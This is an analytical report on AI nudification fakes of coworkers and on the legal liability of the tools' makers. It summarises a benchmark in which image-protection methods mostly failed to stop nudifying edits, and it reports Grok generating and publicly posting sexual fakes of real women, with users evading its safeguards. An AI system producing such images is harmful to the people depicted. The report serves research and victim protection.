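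The woman also needs access to the image to compute its hash. At the second stage of the example, she has only heard that two coworkers saw a picture on a phone, so she has nothing to submit. At the third stage, matching helps only if the company that runs the work chat uses it. It is most valuable at the fourth stage, when strangers keep reposting the same file.

### Provenance marks

A provenance mark records where an image came from. Some providers attach a signed record to the image file stating which tool made or edited it, but a screenshot of the image does not include that record. Other providers put a pattern into the picture itself that software can detect but people cannot see, as Google does with its SynthID watermark. This pattern is harder to remove, though heavy editing can damage it.

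Neither kind of mark prevents anyone from making or sharing an image. A sexual image shared in a work chat is humiliating whether or not colleagues think it is real, so a "made with AI" label would not help much. The marks are more useful as evidence. A worker can use one to prove to her manager that a nude is fake, and a provider may be able to trace a marked image to the account that made it. An unmarked image may still be fake, since people who run their own models can switch marking off.

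### Protecting a photograph before posting it

The person in a photograph can also try to make it harder to edit. Several research groups have written software that adds noise to a picture that people barely notice but that interferes with an image model's calculations. If this worked, an employer could treat every portrait in its staff directory before publishing it.

*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to test this protection against nudification. Earlier studies had mostly tested harmless edits, such as changing the background behind a man. To avoid undressing real people, the researchers generated 648 pictures of fictional clothed adults, three for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four settings. They applied four published protection methods to the pictures, then used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available model, to replace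 part of each picture with a naked body.

In this kind of editing, the user marks the area that the software should redraw. This marked area is called a mask. The protection software also assumes a mask when it calculates its noise. The researchers prepared 11 masks for each picture to see what happened when the user's mask differed from the assumed one.

Two programs scored each result. A body-part detector gave 1 if it found exposed parts and 0 otherwise, and a second program measured the proportion of exposed skin, from 0 to 1. The sum of the two is the sexualisation score *S*, and the defence score is 1 − *S*/2. A defence score of 1 means the programs found no nudity.

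The table shows each method's average defence scores for pictures it protected assuming the editor would mark exactly the body.

| Method | Editor marks exactly the body | Editor marks a slightly wider area | Editor marks body and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.489 | 0.146 | 0.194 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.328 | 0.174 | 0.190 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.257 |
| AdvPaint | 0.951 | 0.739 | 0.385 |
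| DiffVax | 0.641 | 0.159 | 0.278 |

Only AdvPaint worked well, and only when the editor marked almost exactly the area the protection was made for. As the marked area grew, its score fell to 0.457 and then 0.283. People who post photographs cannot know which area a stranger will mark, and common editing software widens that area automatically. DiffVax scored 0.641, but it left clearly visible noise on the pictures, which makes the result less impressive. PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard did worse than no protection when the marked area matched the one the protection was made for.

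Scores are comparable only within a column, because even the scores of unprotected pictures vary a great deal with the mask. AdvPaint still scored 0.739 with a slightly wider mask, compared with 0.146 for unprotected pictures, so the researchers overstate the result when they write that a slight widening breaks every method. Three of the methods, including AdvPaint, also made the face in the result much harder for software to recognise, a possible benefit that the defence score doesn't measure. This may not help much in a workplace, since the man who shares the picture can say who it is meant to be.

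The tests used a model from 2022. Many current editors change a whole picture from a written instruction without a mask, so the exact scores may not apply to them. For now, an employer should not tell staff that treated portraits are safe, because the treatment may fail and colleagues can also take their own untreated photographs.

### Whether controls at the large providers matter

People who favour strict controls at the large providers argue that most colleagues who might make such an image are not experts. They have a chatbot on their phone, a photograph from the staff directory and an idea they think is funny. If the chatbot refuses, many will give up, and those who look for a dedicated site can no longer tell themselves that they are only joking.

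Sceptics answer that anyone who wants such an image can get it elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* found links to 54 commercial nudification tools on Reddit. Cui and colleagues attributed 42.7% of the synthetic sexual images they found on 4chan to the Stable Diffusion family of models, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, another open model. The developers of these models cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

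The 4chan figures support the sceptics less than they seem to. They rely on a commercial detector's estimate of which model made each picture, and the model family it identified most often accounted for less than half of the images. More importantly, people who post on a board for sexual fakes have already gone looking for them, so they poorly represent office workers who have never visited such a board. An office worker could still ask the board's users to make the picture for him, as some posters do with photographs of coworkers.

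Grok is better evidence about casual users. Open models and nudification sites were available throughout 2025, yet the number of images from Grok rose about fourteenfold within days once editing was easy and Musk had publicised it. Such a rise would be unlikely if people who wanted sexual images had already been getting them elsewhere. The rapid fall in January also suggests that one company's limits can greatly reduce public abuse, though some users may just have moved to Grok's private app.

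The sceptics are right that safeguards do little to stop determined users, since activity on other forums did not fall after MrDeepFakes closed. But a colleague acting on impulse is probably more like the people who tried Grok in January than like a regular on those forums, so strict controls at the large providers are well worth having. They will achieve more if app stores, search engines and advertising networks also make nudification tools hard to find. Otherwise, a colleague whose request is refused may find another tool within minutes.

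No study has recorded which tools people used to make fakes of coworkers, so researchers don't know how much of the misuse by colleagues these controls prevent. Employers, police and courts often learn which tool was used when they investigate a case. If they published this information, even without names, researchers could see whether the typical maker used a mainstream chatbot, a nudification site or a model on their own computer.

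## When makers of the tools are liable

In the four-stage example, the company that runs the image generator is involved from the first stage, before the employer could know anything. It receives the staff portrait and the request, and its system returns the fake. The law is mostly unsettled on whether the company shares legal responsibility with the man who typed the request. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of a claim by a depicted adult against the company behind a general image generator.

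### The argument for liability

A model provider is a company that builds or offers an image-generating system. The case for holding it liable is that its system makes the image, that it can foresee the misuse, and that it could feasibly prevent that misuse. If all three claims are true, the provider resembles a manufacturer that sells a saw without the guard it could have fitted.

The premise that the system makes the image is plausible because the user supplies only a photograph and a sentence, and the software supplies the body. The objection is that the user chose the woman and asked for her to be undressed, so the software only carried out his decision, as Photoshop does when someone paints the same picture by hand. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, a 2026 ban on nudification tools, answers this by exempting tools that need the user's own "technical skill". That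 is a sensible line, since the less the user contributes, the more of the picture comes from the system. The user is still responsible, but the toolmaker can be liable for the same harm.

Foreseeability is easy to show against xAI, at least since January 2026, and Fontana and colleagues found that the misuse of Grok persisted throughout their study. Negligence requires only that the risk was foreseeable enough to guard against, so a provider does not have to know which users will misuse its system. A provider could cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that social networks were not liable for aiding a terrorist attack just because they knew that terrorists used their services. But that case was about aiding someone else's wrong, which, unlike negligence, requires conscious participation.

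The best evidence on prevention comes from xAI itself. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) points out that xAI admits it can switch off the relevant feature selectively. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok changed in Minnesota before a court ruled on the ban. The objection that filters miss some requests and cannot detect consent is a good reason not to hold a provider liable for every image that gets through, but it does not excuse a provider that left out safeguards its competitors were using.

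The argument for liability is strongest against the makers of dedicated nudification tools, some of which advertise with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want". In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a company that distributes a tool in order to promote copyright infringement is liable for its users' infringement. By analogy, a nudification site should be liable for what its users make. That rule is hard to apply to a general chatbot whose terms forbid such images, so a claim against its provider would have to rest on careless design. The argument is weakest against the developer of an open model, who cannot control downloaded copies.

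### Section 230 and generated images

Even a careless provider may have a defence in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information provided by somebody else. It overrides inconsistent state laws but not federal criminal law. The statute defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so a service has no protection for content that it helped create.

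If someone uploads a finished fake to a forum, section 230 will usually protect the forum from the depicted person's claim. If a chatbot generated the fake, protection depends on whether the chatbot's provider is partly responsible for creating it. Providers can cite *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003), in which the Ninth Circuit protected a dating site after somebody used its questionnaire to build a false profile of an actress. The depicted person can cite *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which the same court held that a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A system that generates a fake nude adds the nudity, which is what makes the image unlawful.

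The second argument is better because the person who filled in the questionnaire chose the false answers, while a man who asks a tool for a nude does not create the image himself. Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have also said it does not cover generative AI, but courts interpret the text and need not follow what its drafters say decades later.

The closest ruling so far concerns advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, the plaintiffs alleged that Facebook's generative AI had helped an advertiser build and polish ads for a fraudulent stock scheme. In March 2026 a federal judge in California let the case continue. On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth*, a companion case about the same kind of fraud, in which the plaintiffs alleged only that Facebook's algorithms had amplified the ads (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026). The cases differed because Meta's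 tools had allegedly produced part of the content in *Bouck*.

*Bouck* was an early-stage ruling. The judge assumed that the allegations were true and made no findings of fact, and the decision does not bind other courts, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions. The headline of Goldman's post says that the plaintiffs later lost and that section 230 does not apply to AI improvements to advertising copy. A depicted worker can therefore cite *Bouck* on section 230, but not as a case the plaintiffs won. Its reasoning should apply more strongly to a nudification tool, which produces everything unlawful in the picture.

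Section 230 still protects companies that only host, sort or moderate what others make:

- A judge dismissed product-design claims against Meta over sex trafficking on Instagram, because they treated it as the publisher of other people's content, according to the opinion on FindLaw.
- In September 2026 another judge dismissed a suit over scam apps in Google's store, though the plaintiffs may amend it, as Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports. An app store that carries nudification tools would raise the same defence.
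- The protection also covers AI that a platform uses to moderate content, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Content Moderation Protected by Platform Shield, Judge Says* (2024).

A woman whose colleague used Grok to make a fake sexual image of her and posted it on X would therefore probably have more difficulty with a claim over X's hosting of the image than with one over Grok's generation of it.

### Suits by depicted people against xAI

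The main test case is *Doe v. X.AI Corp.*, a proposed class action filed in federal court in California on 23 January 2026. The complaint alleges that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls but failed to add safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

The plaintiffs' experiences differ in ways that matter for workplace cases. KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that one plaintiff, known as Ohio Doe, posted a photograph on 1 January and says that Grok created and publicly posted at least six altered versions within two days. If she is right, xAI's system both made the pictures and published them. Another plaintiff, South Carolina Roe, is not alleged to use X. She alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor, and those images did not appear on X. Her claim depends only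 on the making of the images, so it is closer to that of a worker whose colleague makes a fake in a private app.

xAI opposed letting the plaintiffs use pseudonyms. It argued that they had no compelling privacy interest, that secrecy would complicate witness interviews and raise costs, and that the public had an interest in knowing who they were. On 30 July the court ruled for the plaintiffs. Internet Cases' *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous* gives its reasons: critics of Grok's deepfakes had commonly faced harassment campaigns, anyone who learned the plaintiffs' names could use Grok to make more images of them, and publicity could lead people to the existing ones. xAI can still learn who they are, because the order covers only public filings, and the court may require full names at trial. The ruling matters to workers because a suit under a woman's own name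 would tell every colleague and future employer that the images exist.

xAI also wanted the case paused or moved to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. The judge refused in late September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Such a clause should be a weaker obstacle for someone like Roe, who is not alleged to have accepted X's terms, and the same would be true of many workers whose colleagues used the tool. No ruling on the merits appears to have followed.

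Minnesota's brief lists other suits against xAI by five children in a class action, two Arkansas families and a British member of parliament. According to the brief, SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. The reserve shows that the company takes the suits seriously, but not that it expects to lose this one.

### X.AI v. Ellison

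Minnesota's ban would avoid much of the argument about negligence. It prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people, or from doing it for them. To nudify is to add an intimate part that the original picture did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to the person depicted. The law also bans advertising such a service. The depicted person can sue for up to three times actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

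Three women testified for the bill after a trusted friend nudified their photographs. He had used pictures of more than 80 women. One witness stopped going to work because she did not know where the images were, another missed two months of work, and the third said she would have to disclose the images when she applied for jobs. Only one legislator voted against the bill.

xAI sued Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It argues that the law breaches the First Amendment because it restricts images according to their content and covers far too many of them. Its example is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. It also objects that the law has no exception for art, news or medicine, that it forbids edits to which the person has agreed, and that it makes a provider liable even if the provider bans such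 images and enforces the ban. Existing laws against publishing the images would, it says, restrict less speech.

Minnesota replies that it regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone may express. A satirist can still make the strongman image by hand in Photoshop, and a consenting adult can take a nude photograph. The state adds that laws against publication work only after someone has found the image, and compares them to setting out buckets instead of fixing the leak. It also cites xAI's own enforcement figures, 50,000 suspended accounts and 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children in 2026, as a sign that existing laws have not stopped the abuse.

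The reply about Photoshop is not fully convincing because it includes the concession that the AI version of the strongman may be illegal. The state also describes nonconsensual sexual images as constitutionally unprotected, citing *State v. Casillas* (2020). In that case the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images, but only after finding that it passed the strictest constitutional test, partly because it punished only intentional acts. The nudification ban does not expressly require intent.

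Minnesota's best argument is procedural. xAI challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it, so under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A few examples about politicians may not be enough, because the state may clearly prohibit much of what the law covers, such as sexual images of children.

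Both sides have taken positions that could hurt them in other disputes. Minnesota argues that xAI is not itself speaking because Grok only facilitates content that users create, and it cites a section 230 case in support. A provider could quote that argument when a depicted woman sues it. The ban expressly leaves section 230 unchanged, so many claims under it would fail if generated images count as the user's content. xAI has so far described the images as ones "that users create". Claiming them as its own speech would strengthen its free-speech case but undermine its section 230 defence.

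The U.S. Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August arguing that Minnesota's nudify ban reaches further than federal law and warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department took no position on whether to block the ban, according to Constantin (2026) in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, but he did not decide the First Amendment question (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification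 Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). Courts normally consider an appeal's chances before granting such an order, so it is a bad sign for the state, though not a ruling that the law is unconstitutional. The order may not protect other providers, because since *Trump v. CASA* (2025) federal injunctions have generally covered only the parties who sued.

### The European Union's ban

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. As lawmakers described their compromise in May 2026, a provider breaks the rule if it markets a system for making such material, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent that use. The safety requirement matters more for general chatbots, and nobody yet knows what regulators will consider reasonable.

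The Act also applies to "deployers", the organisations and people that use an AI system under their own authority. It exempts purely personal, non-professional use, so a worker who makes a fake at home for himself does not breach the ban, though he may be committing a crime under national law. The Act does not cover systems built solely for scientific research. Its exemption for open-source software does not extend to prohibited practices, so a developer cannot avoid the ban by releasing a nudification tool as open source.

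The Act's maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. The depicted person receives none of this money. She can complain to a national authority, but the Act gives her no claim for compensation.

The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software, may also help a woman depicted in a fake. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, and breach of a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that the product was defective. But an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. She would probably need to show a medically recognised psychological injury, and a court would have to accept that the image generator caused it.

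### Other regulators

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, citing the risks of manipulated sexual images and child sexual abuse material from Grok. The case concerns how X assessed and reduced those risks, so the Commission does not have to decide who created any particular image. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

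In Britain, Ofcom opened its own investigation of X that month. It said the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate images that the standalone Grok service made for a user in private, which is how many people would make a fake of a colleague. The data-protection regulator then opened investigations of X and xAI. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also created an offence of making or supplying nudification tools. Because the offence concerns tools designed to make intimate images, it is poorly suited to a general chatbot that people misuse.

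Australia's eSafety Commissioner formally warned a British company in 2025 that its nudification services broke Australian rules, and the company later withdrew them from the country. The commissioner relied on rules against child sexual abuse material because people had used the services to make images of school students, but the withdrawal also protects adults. The Australian government has also promised to restrict access to nudification tools generally.

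### When a colleague used the tool

If the man in the example used a general chatbot on his own account, the woman can sue him wherever the law gives her a claim. She can also sue the provider, but in the United States she would first have to overcome section 230 and then prove careless design, and no court has established how she could do so. Her employer is not liable for the chatbot, but it can be liable for the harassment under the ordinary rules. The provider may also sue the man, as xAI has begun to do with users who it says evaded Grok's safeguards to make sexual images.

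If the employer licensed the chatbot, the harassment test stays the same, but the evidence differs because the employer chose the tool, could have restricted it and may hold logs of the request. The employer might also be covered by laws aimed at toolmakers. Minnesota's ban covers anyone who "owns or controls" the software, which would include a company that runs an open model on its own servers and lets staff use it to undress people in photos. With an ordinary subscription, the provider has most of the control. In the EU, an employer is a deployer of the systems its staff use for work, but it is untested whether the employer "uses" a system when an employee breaks company rules.

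An employer that has to compensate the woman may want the provider to pay a share. It probably cannot demand one under Title VII, because the Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that the statute gives employers no right to contribution. State law sometimes allows contribution between parties who are liable for the same injury.

In Britain, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets someone who is liable for damage recover a share from anyone else liable for the "same damage". The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Brennan v Sunderland City Council* (2012) that employment tribunals cannot decide such claims, so the employer would have to bring its claim in a civil court.

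An employer seeking contribution from a provider must show that both are liable for the same injury, which is a serious obstacle in both countries. The provider's alleged wrong is making the image, while an American employer is usually liable because it received a complaint and failed to stop what colleagues were doing with the image. A court could treat these as separate injuries. The employer would also have to prove that the provider was liable to the woman, a question no court has answered. No court appears to have decided a contribution claim of this kind.

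A contract claim is a more realistic route. If the provider broke a promise that its image editor would refuse to undress real people, the employer can sue for breach without proving that the provider owed the woman anything. Standard terms rarely help, because they commonly cap the provider's liability and may require the customer to cover losses caused by its own users. A large employer can try to negotiate a specific promise about such images, an indemnity if the safeguard fails, and access to the logs. A small firm usually has to accept the standard terms, so it would do better to test the product before buying, using a consenting adult's clothed photograph and asking only for a change into swimwear.
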